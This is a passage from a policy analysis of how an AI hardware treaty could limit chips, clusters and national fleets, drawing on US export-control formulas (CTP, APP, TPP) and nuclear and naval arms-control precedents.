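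The extra condition restricts only chips that are strong in both quantities. A text-generation chip with full bandwidth and a quarter of the arithmetic has a sum of 1.25, so it is unaffected. The rule suits negotiators who worry most about hardware that is good at everything, or about jobs that need both quantities at once. Those worried about text generation have to lower the bandwidth ceiling itself.

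### Why an index pushes designs towards its extremes

Suppose that a chip's useful capability is really 0.6a + 0.4m, but the treaty counts 0.5a + 0.5m. A designer at the limit gives up one unit of bandwidth, losing 0.4 of capability, and adds one unit of arithmetic, gaining 0.6. The next trade is just as profitable, so the designer continues until the bandwidth is gone. Capability rises from 1.0 at a = m = 1 to 1.2 at a = 2, m = 0, and the treaty score stays at 1 throughout. The designer gains from such trades whenever

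value of arithmetic ÷ value of bandwidth ≠ weight of arithmetic ÷ weight of bandwidth

and moves towards the quantity that the formula undercounts.

A chip with no memory bandwidth would be useless, so real designs stop short of the end of the line. How far they go depends on how quickly the true rate of substitution changes along it. For example, generating text for a few dozen users at once takes 37 operations per byte and needs only 0.24 units of arithmetic for each unit of bandwidth. The best chip for this job on the equal-weight line has a bandwidth ratio of 1.62 and an arithmetic ratio of 0.38, which makes it 62% faster than any chip that separate ceilings would permit.

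Changing the weights would reduce this gain but could not remove it while arithmetic had any weight, because the job leaves most of the arithmetic allowance unused and the index lets the designer trade the unused part for bandwidth. A designer of training chips can instead trade bandwidth for arithmetic. No single set of weights can match the true rate of substitution, because that rate differs from job to job.

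The distortion is smaller when one type of chip has to do everything. For a reinforcement-learning run that spends 80% of its time generating text and 20% updating the model on a reference chip, the best design on the equal-weight line is only 11% faster than the reference. But an owner who builds separate chips for the two phases and runs them at the same time gains much more. If the rule applied to fleet totals, the index would allow a fleet with 1.6 times the reference bandwidth and 0.4 times the arithmetic, which in the ideal case would do 60% more work than a fleet under separate ceilings.

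Negotiators could limit the trade by bending the line outwards:

Score = (0.5a^p + 0.5m^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the equal-weight sum. As p rises, the boundary bulges towards the rectangle. At p = 2, the boundary is a quarter of a circle and bandwidth can't exceed 1.41 times the reference level. Both the arithmetic-heavy chip (1.15) and the memory-heavy chip (1.30) become illegal. At p = 10, the maximum bandwidth is 1.07 times the reference level, and the rule is almost the same as separate ceilings but much harder to explain.

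### Composite Theoretical Performance

US controls on computer exports show how an index becomes outdated. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department began using composite theoretical performance (CTP) in 1991 to decide which computers needed a licence. A 2006 Federal Register notice sets out the calculation.

An exporter first found the fastest rate of each computing element, roughly each arithmetic unit, and multiplied it by a factor for the length of the numbers:

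L = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

The exporter then added up the elements, from the fastest to the slowest, with a discount on every one after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is an element's adjusted rate, and C is the discount factor. For elements that shared memory, C was 0.75. For elements that did not share memory, C fell from 0.75 for the first 32 elements to 0.60, then 0.45, and finally 0.30 beyond the 256th. The formula reduced C further if an element's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second.

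CTP was a weighted sum with an allowance for interconnect, and both parts became outdated. The length factor was 1 for 64-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers, so a processor that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored twice as high for the 16-bit operations. When ordinary processors gained fast short operations for multimedia, their scores rose even though they became little faster at scientific work. According to the notice, CTP overstated their performance by up to a factor of two.

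The interconnect term stopped distinguishing between machines. Under the formula, 300 identical fast processors with separate memory counted as 143 whether their links carried 20 megabytes per second or 1,250, the level above which the same notice controlled external network equipment. GAO reported in 2000 that the measure did not account for interconnection methods. The formula technically did include them, but at such low speeds that the criticism was fair.

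Officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that a system's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They still considered the measure adequate for a single computing element, and advised the government to re-evaluate any measure every two years. By 2000, the experts GAO consulted called the measure outdated and invalid, but the government did not replace it until 2006.

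GAO found a second problem, which a better formula would not have solved. People had combined computers that needed no licence into clusters rated at about 70,000 million operations per second, well above the licence threshold of 28,000 million for countries such as China and Russia.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is a much simpler weighted sum:

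APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate for floating-point operations of 64 bits or longer, the kind that scientific simulations use. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply each instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The licence threshold was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A vector machine reached it at 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion, so the formula counted one operation on a vector machine as equal to three on any other.

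The officials who chose the weights compared both kinds of machine on benchmarks and applications, and called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of the relative performance. APP also corrected CTP's main error, rating cheap clusters as highly as specialised supercomputers. But it did so by putting every processor into one of two categories, which gives designers a reason to build chips that just miss the higher-scoring one. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers) that hold at least 64 numbers each. A designer who shortened the registers to 63 numbers would cut the chip's score by two-thirds. The notice records no case of this, and the history of both formulas is better evidence of poor measurement than of deliberate gaming.

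APP is now a poor measure of AI hardware because it excludes calculations on short numbers. Officials left these out in 2006 because they inflated the ratings of ordinary processors. AI accelerators now do most of their work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and under APP a processor that can't do 64-bit calculations has a rate of zero. BIS therefore had to write a different measure for the 2022 chip controls.

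Replacing a formula also means converting every limit written in the old units. For several of its lower thresholds, BIS found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated that chip's APP, and rounded up. The new limit depends on the choice of chip. A vector processor with the same 64-bit speed as the reference chip would have produced a limit three times as high. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on each reference chip, and every party would prefer one that favoured its own hardware.

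### Who sets the weights, and for how long

Sellers helped set the American formula. GAO later reported that, after its criticism, Commerce's technical advisory committee convened a panel of government and industry representatives to develop a new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a web page for exporters, includes a guide to calculating APP that the agency prepared with the same committee. The 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that does not include China, then adopted the formula and the threshold.

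Outsiders could not fully check the threshold. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that agencies had not documented how they arrived at 0.75. It also found that 28 of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they had compared data from government, industry, academia and intelligence sources.

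The United States and China would have less reason to trust each other's figures, and each could calculate in advance which weights favoured its own chips. They might still agree on weights as a policy bargain without agreeing on the technical facts, as the START negotiators did when they counted bombers at less than their full capacity. Designers would still exploit any difference between the agreed weights and the true rate of substitution.

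They would also need frequent revision. BIS gave memory bandwidth no weight in October 2023 and capped it 18 months later. CTP lasted 15 years, but the government's own experts considered it invalid for at least the last five.

Levels also go out of date, whether parties use separate ceilings or an index. The American threshold for sensitive countries, for example, rose from 28,000 million operations per second in August 2000 to 190,000 million in 2002. With separate ceilings, parties only have to revise the levels, but with an index they also have to revise the weights.

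### Performance on agreed workloads

The parties could instead run a set of agreed programs on each chip and cap the measured speed. Research on scientific computing suggests that simple formulas predict performance badly. *How Well Can Simple Metrics Represent the Performance of HPC Applications?* (Carrington, Laurenzano and colleagues, 2005) tested predictions for real applications on a range of high-performance computers. Single metrics were inadequate, and weighted sums did poorly even with the best possible weights. A method that combined a trace of what each application does with simple measurements of each machine reached an average accuracy of 80%.

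The choice of programs would then matter as much as the choice of weights does in an index. *Measuring High-Performance Computing with Real Applications* compared three computer platforms, and each was the best on some applications and the worst on others. *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (2018) examined 20 small programs that represent scientific work and found that arithmetic speed appeared to limit only six. The program that represents weather forecasting used about 6% of the machine's peak. AI work is less varied, so a short list of programs might represent it better, but the ranking of the three imaginary chips still depends on the mix of work. If a test spends half its time on a reference chip doing arithmetic-limited work and half doing bandwidth-limited work, the balanced chip scores 0.90, the memory-heavy chip 0.65 and the arithmetic-heavy chip 0.51. If the bandwidth-limited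 share is 80%, the memory-heavy chip scores 1.06 and becomes illegal.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle. The Commerce Department defended its use of a public supercomputer ranking partly by arguing that manufacturers who overstated their results would lose credibility and sales. Under a cap, however, the owner wants a low result, and slow software would be enough to produce one. Chen's two programs for compressed models differed in speed by a factor of 2.6 on the same chip. In 2000 the advisory committee noted that results on Linpack, a standard benchmark, changed with the operating system, and industry representatives told GAO that designers could get around any benchmark the government chose. Peak specifications are poorer measures of useful speed, but an owner can't lower them by running bad software.

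Workload tests would therefore be more useful for setting limits than for enforcing them. The two governments could jointly test a few chips, learn which quantities matter for which jobs, and then write the ceilings in terms of specifications. Wichmann (2005) describes a test suite that would work for this purpose. It added separate tests of memory and interconnect to Linpack, for a total of 23 tests in eight categories.

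### The case for an index and the case for separate ceilings

An index works best when the quantities replace each other at a steady rate. TPP is a good example, because many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers they process are half as long, so a designer gains little by switching formats. A weighted sum also lets each party use its whole allowance on the hardware it makes best, and the fleet's score is the sum of its chips' scores. Scores based on a product don't add up this way, so the parties would have to specify whether they score each chip separately or only the fleet's totals.

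In the roofline model, separate ceilings on two quantities that serve different functions guarantee that no permitted chip is faster on any job than a chip at both ceilings. Negotiators therefore don't have to predict which jobs will matter. An index can't provide this guarantee. The equal-weight sum, for example, allows a specialised chip to be almost twice as fast as the reference chip at the job it specialises in.

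The roofline model includes only two of the five quantities, and the guarantee does not cover better software, which would raise speed under either rule. The guarantee also leaves parties with unused allowances if their chips have different proportions from the ceilings. Published proposals nevertheless keep restrictions on different quantities separate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or delay, and two include limits on arithmetic rate. The paper lists these as separate policies and has no category for a combined score.

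Negotiators can combine both methods in one treaty by using an index within each kind of hardware quantity, such as TPP for arithmetic in different number formats, and setting a separate ceiling on each kind. They would then need exchange rates only between close substitutes, where engineers can measure the rate and designers gain least from an error in it.

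## Whether limits apply to the chip, the cluster or the country

Negotiators who settle on separate ceilings still have to decide whether each one applies to a single chip, a cluster (a group of chips linked to work on one job) or a country's whole fleet. An owner can offset a ceiling on each chip by buying more chips. A national ceiling prevents that but lets the owner put every permitted chip in one cluster. The choice also depends on the quantity, because only some hardware quantities add up across a country.

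### Which quantities add up

A quantity is additive if the total for two groups of chips equals the sum of the groups' totals, however the owner arranges the chips. Arithmetic throughput is additive, so ten thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 158 million whether they are in one hall or a hundred. Memory capacity and memory bandwidth are also additive, and so is power if the parties agree on whether to count cooling.

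A cluster's useful interconnect can't be calculated by adding up the bandwidth of its chips, because it also depends on how they are wired. Suppose an owner has 1,024 chips, each able to send 450 gigabytes per second and receive the same. Under the BIS definition, which counts both directions, their links total 921,600 gigabytes per second. The owner could wire them as 128 separate servers of eight chips, or join them all in one large network. Engineers compare such layouts by bisection bandwidth, the traffic that can pass between two halves of a system split at its weakest point. That figure is zero for the separate servers but can reach 512 × 450, or 230,400, gigabytes per second in each direction for the single network.

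Two such networks with no link between them have a joint bisection bandwidth of zero, not 460,800. A national ceiling on the sum of all link speeds would therefore restrict the wrong thing. If the ceiling were half of what the fleet's chips could use, the owner could remove the links from the half of the chips that serve users and keep full speed on the half that train models. Interconnect caps make sense only per chip or per cluster.

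Wiring also affects how much use an owner gets from the quantities that do add up. A hundred separate servers, each with eight H200s, have 112,800 gigabytes of memory in total. If each server holds its own copy of a 671-gigabyte model, 45,700 gigabytes remain for users' conversations. If fast links let all the servers share one copy, 112,129 gigabytes remain, almost two and a half times as much. Real operators would keep more than one copy, so the gain would be smaller.

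### What each level stops

| Level of the ceiling | What it restricts | How an owner offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The strength of each accelerator | Buying more chips |
| Cluster | The largest job that one machine can do | Building more clusters, or linking them |
| Country | The total work the fleet can do | Putting the whole allowance in one cluster |

Huawei's CloudMatrix, which combines 384 weaker chips, is an example of the first kind of offset. The last kind matters most for training. DeepSeek trained its model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic throughput as H100s. Under a national ceiling equal to the throughput of 100,000 H100s, a country could run 48 projects of that size at once. It could also put all the chips in one cluster and train a single model with almost 49 times as much computing in the same period, if the cluster ran as efficiently.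 Both options use the same national total, but a government worried about the most capable models would care which one the other side chose.

A cluster ceiling would prevent the single large run but would not prevent 48 smaller ones, or even 480. It would do little to limit inference, because each cluster can serve its own users independently.

### Computing capacity within a fixed volume

US export rules have included a cluster limit since October 2022. They define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. An exporter that knows a chip is going into such a machine in China needs a licence even if the chip is below the thresholds for individual chips. The rule therefore restricts offsetting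 a per-chip limit by collecting many permitted chips in one place.

The definition is based on density, which an owner can lower by leaving more space between the racks. A signal crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in about half a microsecond, so a cluster that fills two or three times the volume loses little speed and can still work as one machine. The main costs are longer cables and a larger building.

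The definition also counts only long number formats, which make up little of an AI chip's work. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 performs about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a system would need 100,000 of them to reach the 64-bit limit. Far fewer chips would reach the 32-bit limit, but the number depends on what counts as 32-bit. An H20 does about 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 4,546 chips would reach the limit. It does about 74 trillion in TF32, an Nvidia format that stores numbers in 32 bits but calculates with fewer, so 2,703 chips would reach the limit if TF32 counts. IFP's assumption that Tencent could have used fewer than about 2,700 H20s fits this stricter reading. A treaty would need to specify the format, because excluding TF32 would permit an H20 cluster about two-thirds larger.

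### National allocations under the diffusion rule

In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which came closer than any other US rule to setting national ceilings. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips without limit, while China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of refusal. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), each remaining country would have received a default allocation of 790 million TPP. A country that made security commitments to the US government could have received up to twice that.

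The default allocation equals about 49,900 H100s. Because the rule counted only TPP, the memory that came with it depended on the chip:

| Chip | Number within 790 million TPP | Total memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,898 | 3.99 million |
| H200 | 49,898 | 7.04 million |
| MI325X | 37,764 | 9.67 million |

A country that chose the MI325X would have had 2.4 times the memory of one that chose the H100, under the same ceiling.

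The allocations also had large exceptions. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), and the White House said such orders would not count against the national caps. Thirty buyers in one country could therefore have imported 807 million TPP in a year, more than the country's default allocation. Companies that passed a security review had separate, larger allowances. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that one approved company could obtain over six times the amount otherwise available to its country. Companies without approval would have had to race each other for the national quota.

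The national allocation did not itself prevent a country from putting all 49,900 H100s in one cluster. The rule did limit how some companies divided their chips among countries, but not among sites. An American or allied company with approval to build data centres worldwide had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million controlled chips could therefore have installed at most 70,000 in India, for example.

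The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. The rule is therefore an example of how officials would write national ceilings, but not evidence of how countries would respond to them.

### The 12-million limit on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced it with a rule that limits who can use a cluster. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in the group.

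National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into numbers of chips. Exceeding it takes 758 H100s or H200s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 574 MI325Xs. The H200 figure comes from dividing the threshold by the chip's 15,832 TPP, and 758 H200s exceed the threshold by only 656 TPP.

A sum of TPP has the same weakness for a cluster as for a chip. If the rule counted H20s, it would take about 5,070 of them to exceed the limit, because each has a TPP of only 2,368. The two clusters would compare as follows:

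| Quantity | 758 H200s | 5,068 H20s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12.0 million | 12.0 million | 1.0 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 106,878 | 486,528 | 4.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3,638 | 20,272 | 5.6 |

For generating text in small batches, the H20 cluster could do up to 5.6 times as much work.

But the rule does not appear to count H20s. It covers chips under entry 3A090 of the control list and computers that contain them, but not separately sold HBM. The H20 meets none of the four tests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set for that entry in October 2023. H20s would therefore add nothing to a data centre's TPP, and a Chinese company could rent any number of them abroad without reaching the threshold. The letters of April 2025 required licences for H20 exports but did not move the chip into the entry. The new rule does let BIS extend its requirement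 to specified items by letter, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, so the agency could close this gap quickly.

The gap probably matters little today, because Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China and foreign data centres have better chips to rent out. It would matter more in a treaty that copied the method. If a fleet total left out every chip below a certain strength, each side could build as many of those chips as it liked.

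### When two data centres count as one

An operator could try to stay below 12 million TPP by dividing its chips between sites, so BIS adds up access across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The link may be digital, so an operator can't escape the rule just by connecting its sites over the internet instead of a dedicated cable. The rule depends on whether the sites work as one, which is harder to measure than distance or volume.

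Sites that actually operate separately still have separate limits. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must combine different restricted customers' access. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H200s in one data centre, their combined access would be 15.8 million TPP, above the limit, but each company's share would be only 1.6 million.

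BIS also applies a second test, based on shares. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an exporter needs a licence under an older control if a restricted company is the exclusive or main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its capacity. The two tests catch different arrangements:

| H200s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50%? |
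|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No (9.5 million) | Yes (60%) |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | Yes (79 million) | No (5%) |
| 10,000 | 700 | No (11 million) | No (7%) |

The company in the last row could make the same arrangement with ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 H200s. If it then used low-communication training to run one job across all the sites, it might turn them into linked data centres, and the operators might not know.

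Renting chips also complicates national ceilings. National Law Review points out that the new control does not reach data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. A treaty could count a rented chip towards the country where it is located, its owner's country or its user's country. If it counted chips only by location, either party could exceed its ceiling by renting abroad. If it counted them by user, the parties would need records of every large cloud customer, and the totals could change daily.

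### Ten H200s and the memory line

The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its threshold for monitoring far lower, at either the computing capacity or the accelerator memory (1,280 gigabytes) of 16 H100s. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if a fast enough network connects them, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same job. The last condition covers distant sites that communicate rarely, which a test of link speed would miss.

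Under a threshold for computing alone, an owner could have 15 H200s without monitoring. The memory condition reduces this to nine, which hold 1,269 gigabytes at 141 gigabytes each. Ten would hold 1,410 gigabytes, which is over the memory line, although their TPP of 158,320 is only 63% of the computing line. For the MI325X, the memory condition reduces the number from twelve to five.

The low threshold also makes splitting much harder. To keep 100,000 H200s below the 12-million threshold, an owner would need 133 sites that did not work together. Staying below the draft treaty's threshold would take 11,112 such sites. But the rule would also cover many small users. An ordinary server holds eight H200s, so a university department with two servers would be over the threshold.

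### Small pods with slow outside links

Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of about 128 with slow links to the outside, which would limit cluster size through the hardware's physical design. DeepSeek used 16 times as many chips to train its model, so one pod of H800s would have needed about two and a half years for the same run.

A model with 671 billion parameters might not fit in the memory of a pod of 128 chips with 80 gigabytes each. With a common training method, the weights, gradients and optimiser records take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 10,736 gigabytes in total, while the pod has 10,240. This is an obstacle rather than a strict limit, because developers can shrink these records or move some of them to the host computers' ordinary memory, though doing so slows training or takes extra engineering.

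A pod defined by its number of chips would become more powerful with every new chip generation. The B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of the H800, so 128 of them could complete the DeepSeek run in about 13 months at the same efficiency. Replacing H800s with H200s would raise the pod's memory from 10,240 gigabytes to 18,048, enough for a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters. Negotiators would do better to define the pod by its total TPP and memory, and to cap its outside link separately.

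The outside link has to be slow in both directions. In reinforcement learning, many pods could generate attempts at a task and send them out as text, which takes very little bandwidth. One central pod would adjust the model's weights, but would then have to send the new weights to all the others. A 671-gigabyte model would take almost eight days to arrive at one megabyte per second, and less than two hours at 100 megabytes per second. An owner could shorten either time by sending only the changes, compressed.

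Pods would hardly affect a company that serves finished models, because its users send and receive text and it needs to load new weights only when it updates the model. A country could therefore build thousands of pods and serve as many users, or run as many copies of a model, as its electricity supply allowed. Pods limit the size of one training run, so limiting total use would also require a national ceiling.

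### Combining the levels

Each level leaves open what another can close:

| Ceilings in force | What an owner can still do |
|---|---|
| Chip and country | Put the whole fleet in one cluster |
| Chip and cluster | Build any number of clusters |
| Cluster and country | Use the full national total in many separate clusters |

Combining cluster and country limits leaves the least room for substitution. National totals would suit the quantities that add up across clusters, with further ceilings on each cluster's arithmetic, memory and outside links. A per-chip ceiling would add little, because a stronger chip already uses up more of both the cluster's and the country's allowance. It would also make each side use more silicon and electricity for the same work.

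The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to a similar combination in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited both the size of individual warships and each country's total tonnage in some classes. A new battleship could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain and the United States could each have at most 525,000 tons of battleships, enough for 15 ships of the maximum size, and Japan could have 315,000 tons, enough for nine.

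The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the total, and the parties soon competed in building cruisers close to the maximum size. By 1930 Japan had built or begun eight of them, and Britain 13, including two for Australia. In the London Naval Treaty of that year, the United States, Britain and Japan added limits on total cruiser tonnage and on the number of cruisers with the largest guns.

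This is fairly good evidence that a limit on each unit needs to be paired with a limit on the total, because the same governments under the same treaty kept to their battleship totals while adding cruisers. The test isn't clean, because Britain wanted cruisers anyway to protect its trade, and the battleship limits freed money and shipyards for other ships.

The treaty also set a minimum size for aircraft carriers, counting a ship towards a country's carrier total only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons so that it would not count, and the London treaty then extended the definition to carriers of every size. An owner could get around the draft AI treaty in the same way, by putting nine H200s in each of many buildings. As with carriers, the remedy is to count every unit towards the national total, and to use a minimum size only to decide which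 sites need monitoring.

An owner can join two clusters by connecting their networks, whereas no navy could join two cruisers into a battleship. This weakens the case for a cluster-level ceiling. A country that kept its clusters in the same building might be able to link them within weeks of leaving the treaty. Putting them at distant sites would delay this for work that needs fast links, but not for training that needs little communication between sites.

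## Freedom to mix hardware under a common ceiling

An agreement that caps a country's whole fleet could set a separate allowance for each kind of hardware, or it could set a common total and let each country choose its own mix. Arms-control negotiators call the second arrangement freedom to mix.

Freedom to mix resembles substitution, because in both cases a party changes the makeup of its forces. But under a common ceiling, the other side has agreed to the exchange. If two countries agree that a bomber counts the same as a missile, either one may scrap ten missiles and buy ten bombers. When Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth in 2023, it didn't have to give up anything in return, because the US rule didn't count memory bandwidth. The agreed ratio still has to be roughly right. If one bomber can do the work of 20 missiles, the limit fails even though the exchange is legal.

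### Vladivostok

By 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had built very different nuclear forces. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), a White House staff paper, traces the difference to early decisions by the United States to build small solid-fuelled missiles and by the Soviet Union to build large liquid-fuelled ones. Soviet missiles had about twice the throw-weight of American missiles. The United States had more warheads, more bombers and better accuracy, and the two countries' total payloads were about equal when bombers were included.

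One way to handle this was an agreement allowing the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVed missiles. President Ford wrote in his memoir, quoted by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, that his defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted equal numbers instead but doubted that the Soviet Union would accept them.

Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on equal numbers at Vladivostok that November. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, the written record of the accord, allows each side 2,400 delivery vehicles: land-based missile launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers. Each side could choose its own mix, except that neither could build new land-based launchers. Up to 1,320 of the total could be missiles with MIRVs, of any type.

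The United States and the Soviet Union would have found it much harder to agree on equal limits without a common total for missiles and bombers. The 1972 freeze covered only missiles and left the Soviet Union with about 650 more launchers. With bombers included, the United States had about 2,300 delivery vehicles and the Soviet Union about 2,500, so a ceiling of 2,400 required the Soviet Union to cut only about 100.

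The two sides still disagreed about exchange rates. The Soviet draft counted every air-launched missile with a range above 600 kilometres as one delivery vehicle. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal objected that the agreed provision covered only ballistic missiles, whereas the draft would also count an American cruise missile then in development. Each bomber could carry 10 to 20 of these missiles. A hundred bombers with 20 missiles each would use 100 places in the total if each bomber counted once, but 2,000 under the Soviet wording. The final text kept the Soviet wording, and the two sides did not agree to count each such bomber once until SALT II.

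The accord also set no direct limits on throw-weight or the total number of warheads. At a news conference reprinted in *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974), a reporter asked Ford how he could call this a cap when either side could keep adding warheads to bigger missiles. Ford answered that the United States could also build heavier missiles if it wanted to, and called that flexibility a benefit of the agreement. The accord allowed both the freedom to mix that Ford defended and the substitution that the reporter described.

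### New START and its expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed more freedom to mix than START I. According to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. These limits did not include sublimits on heavy and mobile missiles, as START I's had. The treaty text, reproduced by Aspenia Online (2010), gives each party the right to "determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces.

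The United States used this right to keep all three kinds of weapon. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute, counts about 1,456 American warheads on 400 land-based missiles, 220 submarine missiles and 60 bombers, an average of just over two for each of the 680 delivery vehicles. A country that preferred large missiles could instead have put ten warheads on each of 155 missiles and left most of its allowance of 700 delivery vehicles unused.

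The treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, but it counted every bomber as one warhead. Like START I's discount, this rule undercounted bombers' weapons, but the cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers restricted the error. The United States already had 680, so it could have added only 20 bombers without giving up missiles. PIR Center points to another weakness in the treaty. Some US missiles had room for more warheads, which the United States could have loaded once the treaty ended.

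Russia suspended its participation in 2023. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020, but both governments said they still respected the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government did not accept it, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

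No binding limit has governed the two arsenals since then. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The White House press secretary, asked on the day of expiry about a temporary agreement to keep the limits, said "Not to my knowledge", according to TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean* (2026). After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks on the subject. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

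Freedom to mix does not seem to have been the main reason the treaty lapsed. American officials complained that the totals left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's whole arsenal, and Trump accused Russia of violating the treaty.

### Three designs for AI fleets

The simplest cap on AI hardware is a single total in H100-equivalents, say one million, which each party may fill with any chips. If the parties convert chips by TPP, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so a party could have a million H100s or about 6.7 million H20s. The H20 fleet would be no faster at pretraining, but it would have eight times the memory bandwidth. It would also need 6.7 times as many large dies, so a party short of silicon would not choose it. An index that counted bandwidth would be inaccurate for other chips and jobs instead.

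A second design keeps the total and adds a sublimit on the most worrying category. At Vladivostok, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that negotiators in strategic arms talks had to deal with total numbers, and then with weapons that had special characteristics, such as MIRVs (White House, 1974). For AI, the special category could be large, tightly linked clusters. Suppose that at most 300,000 of the million H100-equivalents may be in clusters of 10,000 or more. The sublimit would hardly affect a party that mainly serves users, but one that mainly trains large models would have to decide which clusters to build.

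The sublimit would not stop a party from putting all 300,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster, so the agreement would also need a ceiling on cluster size. The other 700,000 could form 70 clusters just below the threshold, each almost five times the size of the one DeepSeek used to train its model. A party could also link smaller clusters after the count. An AI agreement could count by type, as SALT II did, and include any cluster whose network can join 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the owner has switched off some links.

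A counting rule like this protects the freedom to mix hardware but also limits it. The Soviet draft in 1974 let each side decide the "types and numbers" of its MIRVed missiles, and Lodal worried that this would undermine the American plan to identify those missiles by type. He advised Kissinger to accept the wording only if any constraints needed for verification still applied. An owner of AI clusters might similarly have to give up some network designs because an inspector couldn't tell which category they belonged to.

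The third design sets a ceiling for each category and allows limited transfers between categories at a fixed rate. SALT I included a simple version, which let each side replace older launchers with submarine launchers one for one. Transfers went in one direction only and were capped at 54 additional submarine launchers for the United States and 210 for the Soviet Union. In an AI agreement, a party could give up part of its arithmetic allowance in return for more memory bandwidth.

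### Converting arithmetic into bandwidth

Suppose each party may have the arithmetic and the memory bandwidth of one million H100s. Under the agreed rate, a party may exchange one H100's worth of arithmetic for one H100's worth of bandwidth. A party that converts 20% of its arithmetic allowance may then have the arithmetic of 800,000 H100s and the bandwidth of 1,200,000.

Whether this exchange is fair depends on the work. The earlier reinforcement-learning run spends 80% of its time generating (limited by bandwidth) and 20% adjusting (limited by arithmetic). With a fifth less arithmetic, adjusting takes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 of the original total time. To finish on schedule, the party has to cut generating from 0.80 to 0.75, which requires 6.7% more bandwidth, or about 67,000 of the 200,000 extra units the agreement gives it.

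Surplus bandwidth = arithmetic converted × (agreed rate − true rate)

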